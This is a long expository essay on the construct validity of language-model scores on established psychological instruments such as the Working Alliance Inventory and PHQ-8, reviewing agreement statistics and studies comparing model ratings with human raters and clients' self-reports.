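# Construct validity when language models score established psychological instruments

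## What a questionnaire measures, and what changes when a model does the scoring

Psychologists use the word construct for an attribute that they cannot observe directly, such as depression, loneliness or the quality of the relationship between a client and a therapist. They measure a construct with an instrument, which is a fixed set of items, response options and scoring rules, usually a questionnaire. A clinician can interpret a score of 14 on a depression questionnaire because decades of research have shown what scores on it correlate with. Researchers now also use large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, to score transcripts of therapy sessions, interviews and chatbot conversations, and they give these scores the same names. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct it is named after.

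Suppose a client tells her therapist in her fourth session that she did not keep the mood diary he assigned, because it felt like school. He thanks her for being honest and suggests that they drop the diary and try something else. She thinks he sounds disappointed, and she says that sounds good, mostly to change the subject. Afterwards she fills in a short questionnaire and circles 3 out of 5 on an item about whether she and her therapist respect each other. A language model given the transcript and the same item returns a 5.

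Neither score is an obvious mistake. The transcript does contain honesty, thanks and a joint change of plan, and the client's 3 reflects something she never put into words. If the model had also given a 3, perhaps because it weighed the missed diary heavily, the scores would have matched but for different reasons. We can't tell from two scores in one session whether they mean the same thing. That requires evidence from many clients, and psychologists worked out in the 1950s what kind of evidence is needed.

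### How a score earns its interpretation

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses cases where no available criterion, the measure against which a new score is checked, is fully adequate. An employer who wants a test to predict job output can validate it by correlating its scores with output. Depression and alliance have no comparable criterion. Expert opinion can also be inadequate. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates an easygoing patient as compulsively rigid, partly because the man leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. A test score that disagrees with that rating may be just as good a sample of the patient's rigidity as his straightening the blotter.

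Instead, they proposed a "nomological network", the set of regularities that a theory predicts between the construct, other constructs and things anyone can observe. Suppose a test correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. That is enough for a researcher who only wants to predict sweating. But to claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety, the researcher has to address other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. This takes more evidence, for example that scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. For the alliance between client and therapist, one part of the network is its link with how well therapy turns out. A meta-analysis abstract carried by the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy reports that correlation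 as .278 over 295 effect sizes.

This gives only bounds on validity, not a single "validity coefficient". Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. If a supposed creativity test correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, which is by definition unrelated to creativity, then at least 16 per cent of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant. If the test correlates .60 with a laboratory task that does require creativity, about 36 per cent is relevant. The relevant share therefore lies somewhere between 36 and 84 per cent.

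In the modern version of the theory, validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, not to the questionnaire. Zhicheng Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research with language models, lists five sources of evidence for an interpretation: the content of the items, how respondents arrive at their answers, the internal structure of the answers, their relations to other variables, and the consequences of using the scores. He also describes a stricter, causal view, in which a measure is valid only if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the score. In the invented session, the client's feeling about her therapist could affect the model's score only through her words, and her words did not express it.

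Studies report most of this evidence using five statistics. A correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, ignoring any constant difference between them. An intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the people or texts rated, rather than from chance or differences between raters. Kappa measures how well two raters agree on categories, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Cronbach's alpha summarises how strongly the items of one scale vary together. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

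Each of these statistics can be high even when the ratings are flawed in another way. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Baihan Lin, 2026), 880 combinations of language model, prompt and scoring method rated 189 interviews for depression. Two of the models, in their typical set-ups, had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80, but one would flag 24 people in every 100 as probably depressed and the other would flag 80. Their AUCs could still be similar because AUC is unaffected by an offset, a rater's average tendency to score high or low. Alpha was an even poorer guide, with a median of 0.91 and essentially no relation to AUC across raters (a correlation of 0.02). Alpha measures internal consistency, which Cronbach and Meehl had already advised test publishers not to list under "validity" without further argument.

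### Crossing traits with methods

Reliability and validity are both forms of agreement between measurements. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, defined reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts that use methods as different as possible. Most real comparisons fall between these extremes.

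They added a second demand. A measure should correlate strongly with other measures of its own construct (convergent validity) and less with measures of different constructs (discriminant validity). Checking both takes at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. Part of the made-up example in their paper looks like this, with reliabilities in parentheses:

| | Trait A, method 1 | Trait B, method 1 | Trait A, method 2 | Trait B, method 2 |
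|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait A, method 1 | (.89) | | | |
| Trait B, method 1 | .51 | (.89) | | |
| Trait A, method 2 | .57 | .22 | (.93) | |
| Trait B, method 2 | .22 | .57 | .68 | (.94) |

For illustration, let A be alliance and B the therapist's empathy, with client questionnaires as method 1 and a language model as method 2. The two values of .57 are the convergent evidence, showing that client and model scores agree fairly well on each trait. As a minimum, these values should exceed the .22 correlation between different traits measured by different methods, and they do. But the model's alliance scores correlate .68 with its own empathy scores, more than they correlate with the client's alliance scores. Both sets of model scores therefore partly reflect the model itself, possibly through a halo effect, in which one overall impression influences separate ratings. Someone who saw only the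 .57 values could not detect this. Campbell and Fiske's last requirement is that the traits show the same pattern of correlations whichever method is used.

Campbell and Fiske's survey of real data gave mostly disappointing results. Schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated .74 with each other, while rated courtesy correlated only .13 with courtesy on a word-association test. When officers and their subordinates rated the officers' leadership, only one of eleven behaviours passed even the minimal comparison. An assessment of clinical psychologists by staff, teammates and the psychologists themselves was among the best results. For assertiveness, staff and teammate ratings correlated .71, but teammate ratings and self-ratings correlated only .46. Campbell and Fiske thought results like these were typical of the best psychology could offer for trait ratings.

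By this standard, agreement among several language models about one text is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity, because the models read the same words, usually under similar instructions. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reports what it calls a construct-validity check on a nine-dimension "empathy" rubric scored by one language model. Four more language models gave 50 conversations an overall empathy score, and the agreement was .748. This makes it less likely that the rubric reflects one model's quirks, but it doesn't test whether anyone receiving the responses would feel understood. *Stable Personas* (2026) reports even closer agreement among three models (an ICC of .90) but is more careful in interpreting it, noting that shared biases could produce it.

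### The main instruments

The Working Alliance Inventory measures agreement on the goals of therapy, agreement on its tasks, and the emotional bond. According to *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance*, the full client form has 36 items scored from 1 to 7, with twelve for each part. The parts are hard to tell apart even when people answer the items. Among the 317 men in that study, they correlated between .70 and .86. There are also shorter versions, as well as forms for the therapist and for an outside observer. According to *Representation Learning for Interpersonal and Multimodal Behavior Dynamics*, the goal and task scores on the client and therapist forms capture each person's *belief* that they agree. People have recently started filling in the client form about software too. *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent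 for Parents* uses the short version for a chatbot, citing evidence of reliability and validity from earlier psychotherapy research.

Studies in this literature usually measure depression with the PHQ-8, the eight-item Patient Health Questionnaire. Respondents report how often over the past two weeks each of eight symptoms has bothered them, including low mood, poor sleep, changed appetite and trouble concentrating. Each answer is scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals range from 0 to 24, and the usual threshold is 10. In a telephone survey of 198,678 Americans, *The PHQ-8 as a measure of current depression in the general population* (2009) found that about half of those scoring 10 or above met the criteria for major depression and only 3.5 per cent had no sign of depression, although the diagnoses came from the same eight answers. *Trends in depressive symptoms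 in Germany's adult population 2008–2023* cites a meta-analysis that used a harder test, comparison with clinical interviews. The threshold identified 86 per cent of people whom interviewers diagnosed with major depression and correctly ruled it out in 86 per cent of the rest.

The UCLA Loneliness Scale has 20 items on how often a person has feelings such as a lack of companionship. *An exploratory psychometric network analysis of loneliness scales* describes it as a measure of subjective feelings, which matters because the number of contacts a person has doesn't determine whether they are lonely. A three-item version covers lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated. For wellbeing, many researchers use the WHO-5, which has five statements about the past two weeks, including one about waking up fresh and rested. They rescale the total to run from 0 to 100. *The WHO-5 Well-Being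 Index*, a systematic review, judged it adequate both as a screen for depression and as an outcome in clinical trials. Newer scales of dependence on chatbots also rely on self-report.

### Client, therapist and observer

Patients and therapists do not fully agree on the alliance either. In *A natural language processing approach reveals first-person pronoun usage and non-fluency* (Ryu, Heisig and colleagues, 2023), their ratings after 28 psychotherapy sessions correlated at 0.56. *A meta-analytic examination of client–therapist perspectives of the working alliance* (Tryon, Blackwell and Hammel, 2007) pooled the literature and found a lower average correlation of 0.36, or about 13 per cent shared variance. Clients also rated the alliance higher than their therapists did, by 0.63 of a standard deviation.

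Observers add a third view. Ribeiro, Colugnati and colleagues (2021), in *Observing the Working Alliance in Videoconferencing Psychotherapy for Alcohol Addiction*, trained seven observers to use the observer form on 19 recorded sessions. The observers agreed moderately with one another (an ICC of 0.67). Their goal and bond scores had low correlations with the therapists' ratings and none with the clients' ratings. That last result is weak evidence, because there were only ten clients and nearly all of them gave top marks. In the final sessions, every client who answered scored the maximum of 84, so those ratings could not correlate with the observers' scores.

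Clients report their own beliefs on the client form, but for one observer item, an outsider judges whether the client believes the problem is being worked on in the right way. Ribeiro and colleagues consider it an advantage that observers are trained in the concept and clients are not. That argument is reasonable if alliance is a property of the interaction that an expert can see, but irrelevant if alliance is how the client experiences the therapist. Researchers have not settled which it is. According to the meta-analysis of outcomes, alliance predicts how therapy goes regardless of who rates it.

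A reasonable benchmark for a model's correlation with client ratings is .36, the correlation therapists achieve after sitting through the session. A model correlation of .40 is therefore not a failure. However, close agreement with trained observers does not show that a model can predict the ratings a client would have given.

### Three substitutions

When researchers write that a language model "measured alliance" or "measured depression", they may have done any of three things, and how far the existing validity evidence applies depends on which one they did.

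A model can fill in an observer form. In *Stable Personas*, three models read narratives from simulated people and completed the observer version of an attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder scale that also has a self-report version. Most of the instrument still applies, because its designers meant the items for an outsider who judges from behaviour, the scoring rules stay the same, and earlier studies show how observer scores should relate to self-reports. But the existing evidence about raters doesn't apply to a model. The ICC of 0.67 in the Brazilian alliance study was measured on seven trained people who watched video, and a model with a transcript has neither their training nor the faces and tone of voice. Researchers therefore have to establish the model's reliability and offset from scratch.

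A model can also fill in a self-report form for someone. Baihan Lin, for example, prompted models to answer the PHQ-8 from an interview, with some prompts asking for answers in the patient's own voice. The items stay the same, and the person's own answers to them provide an unusually direct criterion. But the response process is lost, because a person answers the sleep item by remembering the past two weeks, whereas a model has only the interview and must guess if nobody mentioned sleep. The evidence for the threshold of 10 does not carry over either, since its accuracy figures describe totals from people's own answers.

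Long before language models, Cronbach and Meehl discussed a similar set-up in tests of "empathy", where a judge briefly observed a stranger and then predicted the stranger's questionnaire answers. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on attributes of the judge that affected how he saw anyone, so a good score was no evidence that he had understood this particular stranger. A judge who knows how people generally answer will do well on average without observing the stranger closely. Baihan Lin reaches a similar conclusion about language models and the PHQ-8.

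A researcher can also write a new code and borrow the name of an established instrument, for example with a prompt that requests a rating of "therapeutic alliance" from 1 to 10. Almost nothing carries over from the original. A good definition in the prompt counts as evidence about content, but the items, scoring, thresholds and known correlations all belong to the established instrument. Psychologists call the assumption that two measures with the same name measure the same thing the jingle fallacy. The nine-dimension empathy rubric is a new measure of this sort, and researchers would have to validate its interpretation from the beginning.

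Researchers disagree about how much evidence such a code needs. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Zhicheng Lin (2026) treats a model that codes text as a research tool. He accepts agreement with human coders or with an established instrument as sufficient, and considers evidence about how the model reaches its answers inapplicable. Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, replies in effect that agreement with coders is only reliability, since a model can reach the right code through a surface feature that happens to accompany the construct. He cites a study in which ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. They agreed with each other at .21 to .35, but each matched whether the pair later exchanged contact details at only about .12. Both had taken negations as rejection. Pita proposes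 breaking the construct into the components that its theory specifies, requiring a passage of text for each, and combining the results by a stated rule.

The evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim. If the claim is that trained coders would have given a transcript a 4, agreement with trained coders is the right evidence and Lin's standard is enough. That standard is not enough to show that the client felt respected. Pita's procedure can expose a model that codes alliance from politeness, but it is not fully sufficient either, because no passage will show a disappointment that the client kept to herself.

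### Construct drift

Construct drift is a change in what a score measures while its name stays the same. When language models do the scoring, drift has three sources, and a single study can contain all of them.

Self-report forms are about what a person feels, but a model scoring a transcript works from what the person said, to a particular listener and for particular reasons. Someone who describes her sleepless nights at length may get a worse score than someone who has just as many and mentions them in passing. This may be happening in Baihan Lin's data, where participants who talked more received more positive screens than their own PHQ-8 answers predicted (a partial correlation of 0.25, and 0.26 in a second set of interviews). The analysis does not establish that talking was the cause, but an eight-item tick-box questionnaire leaves much less room for such an effect.

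Prompts take the place of items. Validation studies test a fixed wording, but each research team writes its own prompt, with its own instructions, examples and answer format, so Pita treats the prompt as part of the instrument. In one of his illustrations, a model coded comments from a single body of text for "authority", a category in moral foundations theory. Without worked examples in the prompt, the model applied the code 96 per cent more often than human coders did, and with examples it applied the code 38 per cent less often. Coding for "care", which is expressed more directly in words, stayed stable when prompts changed. Constructs that require more inference, such as alliance, are probably more sensitive to changes in the prompt.

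A printed questionnaire from 2009 is the same today, but companies update their models, sometimes without announcing it. Zhicheng Lin lists these unannounced updates among the common reasons studies can't be repeated. Even a small change can affect the results. When Baihan Lin ran one model as a compressed file with different software and kept every other choice the same, a median of 21 per cent of screening decisions changed.

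*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) makes the same point in terms of reliability. Three models rated how appropriate language learners' replies were. Treating those three models as the whole instrument, instead of as a sample of possible models, raised the reliability coefficient from .93 to .98. The higher figure applies only to this panel's judgments, not to those of capable models in general. If a clinic tracks its patients' alliance scores for a year and its supplier replaces the model in June, the clinic has in effect changed questionnaires, and the scores alone don't show when.

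## Comparisons with human raters who read the same text

Most researchers who check a model's scores compare them with the scores of people who read the same text. They choose a form or write a rubric, train several people to use it, and have them rate a sample of transcripts. The model gets the same transcripts and, usually, the same instructions. The researchers then report how closely its scores match the human ones, ideally next to how closely the humans match each other. This method requires no contact with clients and works on old or even invented transcripts. If the model does well on the sample, researchers often use it to score hundreds or thousands of transcripts that nobody has rated.

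### Alliance in online text counselling

Li, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Therapeutic Relationship between Counselors and Clients in Online Text-based Counseling*, made an early and unusually detailed comparison of this kind. They collected 859 text-based sessions between nine counsellors and 82 clients. They used the short observer form of the Working Alliance Inventory, which has 12 items scored from 1 to 5, four each for goals, tasks and bond. Four people wrote guidelines describing what each score on each item looks like in a text conversation, with 3 meaning no evidence either way. Three of the four then rated 79 sessions, which came from only eight clients. Their averaged ratings had an ICC of 0.69.

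Four models rated the same 79 sessions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Sonnet and the Chinese model GLM-4. Each rated them with the item alone, then with a generic key ("some evidence for" and so on), then with the detailed guidelines, and finally with the guidelines plus an instruction to cite evidence. GPT-4 did best in the last set-up, with an average correlation of 0.50 with the human scores. Claude 3 was almost level, GLM-4 reached 0.47 and GPT-3.5 only 0.32.

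Noise in the human ratings explains part of the shortfall. If their reliability is 0.69, even perfectly accurate ratings would correlate with them at only about 0.83, the square root of 0.69. Dividing 0.50 by 0.83 gives 0.60, a rough estimate of GPT-4's correlation with error-free human ratings. With only 79 sessions, a single item's correlation of 0.50 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.31 to 0.65, and the uncertainty is greater still because sessions with the same client resemble each other.

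The average also hides large differences between items. These are some of GPT-4's correlations with the human raters, next to the human raters' own ICC:

| Item | Human ICC | Item alone | Generic key | Detailed guidelines | Guidelines and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement about the steps to take | .60 | .57 | .64 | .56 | .60 |
| Client believes the approach is right | .76 | .24 | .25 | .59 | .55 |
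| Mutual liking | .65 | .01 | .13 | .23 | .31 |
| Client is confident in the counsellor | .71 | .52 | .63 | .51 | .45 |
| Client feels appreciated | .62 | .50 | .39 | .61 | .61 |
| Average of all 12 items | .69 | .39 | .39 | .50 | .50 |

Li and colleagues report that detailed guidelines raised correlations by an average of 23.6 per cent over the generic key, with relative gains ranging from 4 per cent for GLM-4 to 45 per cent for GPT-3.5. But with the guidelines, all three of the stronger models agreed less with human raters on the items about the steps to take and the usefulness of the current activity. An earlier version of the study, *Automatic Evaluation for Mental Health Counseling using LLMs* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024), contains the guidelines in English, and there the top score for agreement about steps describes a client who is strongly dissatisfied with the therapy. If the models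 received that wording, a drafting or translation error could explain some of the loss, but not all of it, because agreement also fell on the client's confidence in the counsellor, where the guidelines make sense.

GPT-4 agreed least with human raters on mutual liking. Without guidelines, its scores were unrelated to theirs, and even in the best set-up the correlation was only 0.31. GLM-4 reached 0.56 on the same item with the same instructions, although its overall average correlation was slightly lower than GPT-4's. A single figure for "alliance" would not show this difference, and neither would a consistency check. GLM-4 gave almost identical scores each time it rated a session (an ICC of 0.99, against 0.72 for GPT-4) but agreed no better with people overall.

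The guidelines for mutual liking also show how improving agreement can narrow what an item measures. A score of 4 requires a counsellor who shows enthusiasm, care and encouragement, and at 5 the client may express gratitude outright. Both a person and a model can find these signs in a transcript, so telling them to look for the same signs brings their scores closer together. But the item then measures expressed warmth rather than liking. A client who is fond of her counsellor but never shows it would probably get a 3.

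### Three levels against seven

In *Automated Working Alliance Assessment in Psychological Counseling Using Gemini and XGBoost*, a different team (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate Psy-Insight, a collection of 951 Chinese and English counselling sessions from books and blogs. The sessions average 12 or 13 utterances, compared with 76 in the text-counselling study. The team wrote its own 11-item rubric, with items such as "goal clarity" and "therapist empathy", so the scores it calls working alliance don't come from an established form. Gemini's safety filters blocked 65 sessions, presumably some of the most sensitive, and the team had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate those.

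Psychology students trained on the rubric rated the same sessions, and their overall scores correlated 0.59 with the model's. When other students rated 100 of the sessions again, the two sets of human scores correlated 0.58 (ICC 0.52). Li and colleagues conclude that the model is about as consistent with trained raters as they are with each other. The correlations support this, but the students' agreement with each other is a low benchmark. The students found it hard to make fine distinctions from a transcript alone.

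For that reason the students could give only 1, 4 or 7 on each item. The model used all seven points, so the team sorted its ratings into three bins before comparing them. Suppose that 1 and 2 become 1, that 3, 4 and 5 become 4, and that 6 and 7 become 7. A student who thinks an item deserves a 5 gives it a 4. If the model gave a 3, that also becomes a 4, and a real difference of two points disappears. If the model gave a 6, that becomes a 7, and a real difference of one point grows to three. Binning can therefore hide disagreement or exaggerate it, depending on where the scores fall relative to the cut-offs.

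The mismatch between the scales also affects the gap between the students' mean (5.37) and the model's (4.91). The gap suggests that the model was stricter, but if the cut-offs had put the model's 5s in the top bin, the same ratings would have produced a higher mean, and the gap might have disappeared or reversed. The team acknowledges that the mismatch biases both the correlation and the average error. Having the model answer on the students' three-point scale would have avoided the problem.

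The team then trained a smaller statistical model to predict Gemini's scores from features of the text. Its predictions correlated with those scores at 0.71 for the Chinese sessions and 0.76 for the English ones. These correlations measure agreement with Gemini rather than with people, so they aren't directly comparable to the 0.59.

### Empathy and counselling technique

Studies of empathy show the same unevenness between items, even with better-qualified raters. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts and three models rate 200 text conversations in which one person shares a problem and another offers support. The ratings covered 21 questions from four frameworks for empathic communication. Median weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones,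 was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This comparison slightly favours the model, because individual experts were compared with each other, while the model was compared with the median of all three experts, which is a steadier target.

The model tended to agree with the experts on the questions where the experts agreed among themselves. The experts agreed well about whether a supporter gave practical advice (0.77) or explored the other person's experience (0.76), since advice and questions are visible in the text, but poorly about whether a response communicated an understanding of that experience (0.29). One framework asks nine questions, most of them about whether a response would make the person feel, for example, understood, validated or accepted. The experts' answers to eight of the nine overlapped so heavily that the questions hardly count as separate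 measures. This overlap may be a halo effect.

More recent models also do well on this kind of test. Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model's ratings had an overall ICC between 0.71 and 0.80 with those of trained students.

The results in *StoryMI* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) are much less encouraging. Language models played both therapist and client in sessions of motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a client's own reasons for changing. GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, and two annotators with clinical psychology backgrounds rated 120 of these conversations on six qualities. The model's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.33 for psychological depth and 0.36 for progress. For coherence, naturalness,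 empathy and adherence to the method, the correlations were all within 0.10 of zero.

Adherence is the most serious failure because the two annotators agreed closely on it (kappa = 0.79). The transcripts evidently contained enough information for a trained person to judge adherence, but the model's scores did not reflect it. A larger model, GLM-5, did little better on adherence and empathy, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.03, but reached 0.54 on progress.

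A more mundane explanation for the empathy result is that scores clustered near the top of the scale. GPT-5-Nano gave the conversations it had generated an average empathy score of 4.90 out of 5, and the human annotators gave those from two of the other generating models averages of 4.97 and 4.95. With so little variation to correlate, a result near zero is weak evidence about whether the model can recognise empathy.

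### High agreement with a low kappa

Crowding into one category lowers correlations, but it makes raw agreement look better. Suppose a human reader and a model each decide whether 100 sessions show a strained alliance, and strain is rare:

| | Model: strained | Model: not strained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader: strained | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Reader: not strained | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

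The model and the reader agree on 92 of the 100 sessions. If each had picked five sessions at random, they would still have agreed on 90.5 per cent on average (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905). Kappa measures the agreement beyond this chance level as a share of the maximum possible beyond it: (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16. The low value is fair, since the model found only one of the five sessions that the reader considered strained. A model that always answered "not strained" would agree with the reader on 95 per cent of sessions but have a kappa of zero.

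Kappa also depends on how common each category is. Suppose a model catches 80 per cent of strained sessions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. If half the sessions are strained, raw agreement is 87.5 per cent and kappa is 0.75. If only 5 per cent are strained, raw agreement rises to 94 per cent while kappa falls to 0.55, although the model is just as good at telling the sessions apart. Readers of a study therefore need the full table, or at least the frequency of each category, to interpret either number.

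*Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of language models as judges in healthcare, describes a study in which three experts labelled 1,080 answers to patients' medical questions on eight qualities. At least two of the three agreed 95.8 per cent of the time, but a chance-corrected statistic similar to kappa was only modest, because a few labels dominated. The 95.8 per cent is also less impressive than it sounds, because at least two of three people must agree when there are two labels, and would agree 78 per cent of the time if they chose at random from three. Five models labelled the same answers and, on average, matched the experts' median label 99 per cent of the time for grammar but only 49 per cent for empathy.

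### What agreement between readers can establish

When a model and trained readers give a transcript the same score, they have interpreted its words in the same way. Agreement makes it unlikely that the model is scoring at random or using its own definition, and it may justify using the model in place of expensive readers on similar texts. But it can't show that either has recovered what the client experienced, because both know that experience only through the transcript, and a trained reader might well have given the invented session with the mood diary a 5 too.

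Even when a model's scores correlate strongly with readers' ratings, they may correlate weakly or negatively with clients' scores. If readers' ratings correlate *a* with the model's scores and *b* with clients' scores, the correlation between the model's and clients' scores can lie anywhere in the range *ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)). For example, if readers correlate 0.30 with clients and 0.50 with the model, the correlation between model and clients could be anything from −0.68 to 0.98. If readers correlate 0.90 with the model, the range is −0.15 to 0.69.

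Agreement can also improve without anyone learning more about the client. In the earlier version of their study, Li and colleagues looked for ratings where one annotator disagreed with the other two and GPT-4's score matched the majority. They asked the dissenting annotators to reconsider after reading the evidence GPT-4 had extracted, without seeing its scores. The annotators changed 103 of 115 ratings, and the ICC rose from 0.69 to 0.71. Because all of these ratings had differed from the majority, changing them was likely to bring them closer to it, whether or not the majority was right. The annotators may well have overlooked something the first time, though, as Li and colleagues suggest.

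Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, compared GPT-4o's scores with clients' own ratings in 793 sessions from the same collection of text counselling. The model's scores for the three parts of the alliance correlated between 0.37 and 0.48 with the clients' ratings, while the counsellors' scores correlated only 0.22 to 0.30. So transcripts do contain some information about what clients feel, which agreement among outside readers could not have established.

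One client in that study arrived late, left early and was polite in between. The team's model, trained on clients' ratings, inferred a high level of respect from the polite wording and missed what the client's behaviour suggested. A human reader who concentrated on the wording could have made the same mistake and agreed with the model. ChatGPT and human raters also shared a mistake in the speed-dating study that Pita cites, where both misread negations.

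All of this assumes that the score should capture the client's experience, but the natural criterion for an observer form is a trained outsider's rating. Li and colleagues also argue that the participants' own ratings are unreliable. In about 21 per cent of sessions, counsellors rated the alliance significantly higher than their clients did, averaging 4.38 against the clients' 2.84. Thirteen of 81 clients gave top marks in more than half of their sessions, which Li and colleagues suspect was partly to please. The outside readers agreed with each other more than they did with counsellors or clients.

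This is a good defence of a limited claim about how a trained supervisor would rate the visible collaboration in a session. The argument against the clients' ratings is weaker, because a client who gives top marks every week may simply be happy with her counsellor. The readers worked from the same text with guidelines they had helped to write, so by Campbell and Fiske's reasoning their agreement is closer to reliability than to validity.

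The observer form also has three items, out of 12, about what the client believes or feels: that the approach is right, that the counsellor can help, and that the counsellor appreciates her. A trained reader can settle whether two people agreed about the next steps, but can only estimate whether the client feels appreciated, which the client knows better. GPT-4's correlation of 0.61 with the readers on the appreciation item therefore measures agreement between two estimates of the client's feelings.

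Even when a trained reader is the right criterion for the ratings, showing that they measure alliance also requires evidence of how they relate to other variables, most obviously client outcomes. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to score the sessions that nobody had rated. Its total alliance scores correlated 0.32 with clients' later reports of how they were doing overall, close to the 0.278 that the meta-analysis found between alliance and therapy outcome. This gives some support to interpreting the scores as alliance. The support would be stronger if the team had ruled out a simpler explanation, that clients whose lives are going well sound more positive in their sessions and the model gives higher scores to sessions that sound positive.

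## Comparisons with questionnaires people answered themselves

In a stricter test, researchers collect a transcript or a piece of writing and a questionnaire that the same person answered at about the same time. They give the model only the text and correlate its scores with the person's answers. By this standard, the model's 5 for the session with the mood diary is an error, because the client circled a 3. Li, Wang and colleagues used this design to compare GPT-4o's alliance scores with clients' own ratings.

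Agreement between a model's scores and people's own answers is harder to interpret if researchers trained the model on questionnaire scores. They pair many texts with the writers' scores and adjust the model until its predictions come close. The model can then rely on anything in a text that tends to accompany a high score, whether or not it is related to the construct. If researchers only prompt a model with a description of the construct and a scale, it has no such pairs to learn from, so shortcuts of this kind are a less likely explanation for any agreement.

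### Patient engagement in 1,131 therapy sessions

Eberhardt, Vehlen and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of large language model rating scales*, built a scale for a model much as psychologists build one for people. The scale was meant to measure engagement, meaning how invested patients are in their therapy and how actively they take part. They used 1,131 recorded sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy with 155 patients at a German university clinic. Software transcribed the recordings with a word error rate of about 27 per cent, but most sentences kept their meaning.

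ChatGPT drafted 120 items from a published theory of engagement, all worded for an observer and rated from 0 to 100. The transcripts were too long to process whole, so the team cut them into 4,574 segments. Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on the clinic's own computer, rated every segment on every item, one item at a time. It was not trained on the patients' questionnaires.

The team then discarded items whose scores barely varied or bunched at one end, and items that did not correlate strongly with the rest. It kept the eight remaining items that correlated best with a set of validation scales. Patients had answered questionnaires about their motivation, the alliance, how well they were coping with their problems and, later, their symptoms. Therapists had rated the alliance and how hard the patient worked between sessions.

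The average of the eight items correlated .41 with patients' motivation, .38 with their alliance ratings, .34 with coping and −.30 with symptoms at session 25. It also correlated .41 with therapists' alliance ratings and .39 with their ratings of effort between sessions. Patients' and therapists' alliance ratings correlated .42 with each other, slightly higher than the .38 between the model's average and patients' alliance ratings.

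These correlations appear to come from the full sample of 155 patients, and the team had picked the eight items because they correlated with these same scales in that sample. Selecting items this way can produce a correlation where no relationship exists. If all 120 items were unrelated to one another and to a questionnaire, the eight items with the highest correlations in a sample of 155 would each correlate with the questionnaire at roughly .15 by chance, and their average would correlate with it at about .44. The real inflation is probably much smaller, because the items that reached the last step overlapped so heavily that it made little difference which eight the team chose.

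Eberhardt and colleagues anticipated the problem and also ran an analysis in which they chose items using two thirds of the patients, tested the resulting scale on the remaining third, and repeated this with many different splits. Cronbach's alpha stayed at .95, and every expected relationship held, though some only narrowly. The coefficient for patient-rated alliance, for example, was 0.167, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.007 to 0.326. This is a regression coefficient, which isn't directly comparable to the .38, so it doesn't show how much the correlation shrank. The scale does seem to measure something real in patients whose data weren't used to choose the items, but .30 to .41 is probably somewhat too high.

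It is less clear whether the scores measure engagement. Most of the eight items concern homework or other effort between sessions, which the model could only infer from what people said in sessions. If the scores measured this effort, they should correlate most with the therapists' ratings of it. Instead, their correlations with the five engagement and alliance measures are all between .34 and .41, as they would be if the model had formed a general impression of how well therapy was going. The study can't rule this out because it has no measure that should be unrelated to engagement. The scores also distinguished between patients better than between the same patient's good and bad sessions. For patient-rated alliance, the coefficient within patients was only 0.041.

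### Emotion and depression in therapy and chatbot conversations

Some of the same researchers took a different approach to sessions from the same clinic. In *Employing large language models for emotion detection in psychotherapy transcripts*, Lalk, Targan and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to recognise 28 emotions using labelled Reddit comments, then applied it to everything that 124 patients said in 553 sessions. They trained more statistical models to predict patients' questionnaire scores from the mix of emotions in each session. The predictions correlated .50 with symptom severity but only .20 with patients' ratings of the alliance. Patients had several sessions each, and the researchers don't mention keeping each patient's sessions together when splitting the data for testing. If the same patients appeared on both sides of the split, both correlations are too high.

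One reason for the difference may be that patients come to therapy to talk about their sadness and fear, while few tell their therapist they are unhappy with him. Curiosity was the strongest predictor of alliance, and more curiosity went with a worse alliance. Lalk and colleagues found that some of the sentences labeled as curious expressed frustration or confusion, as when a patient asked, "And you're a psychologist, or what?" The curiosity label had worked tolerably well on Reddit, but its meaning was partly different in therapy.

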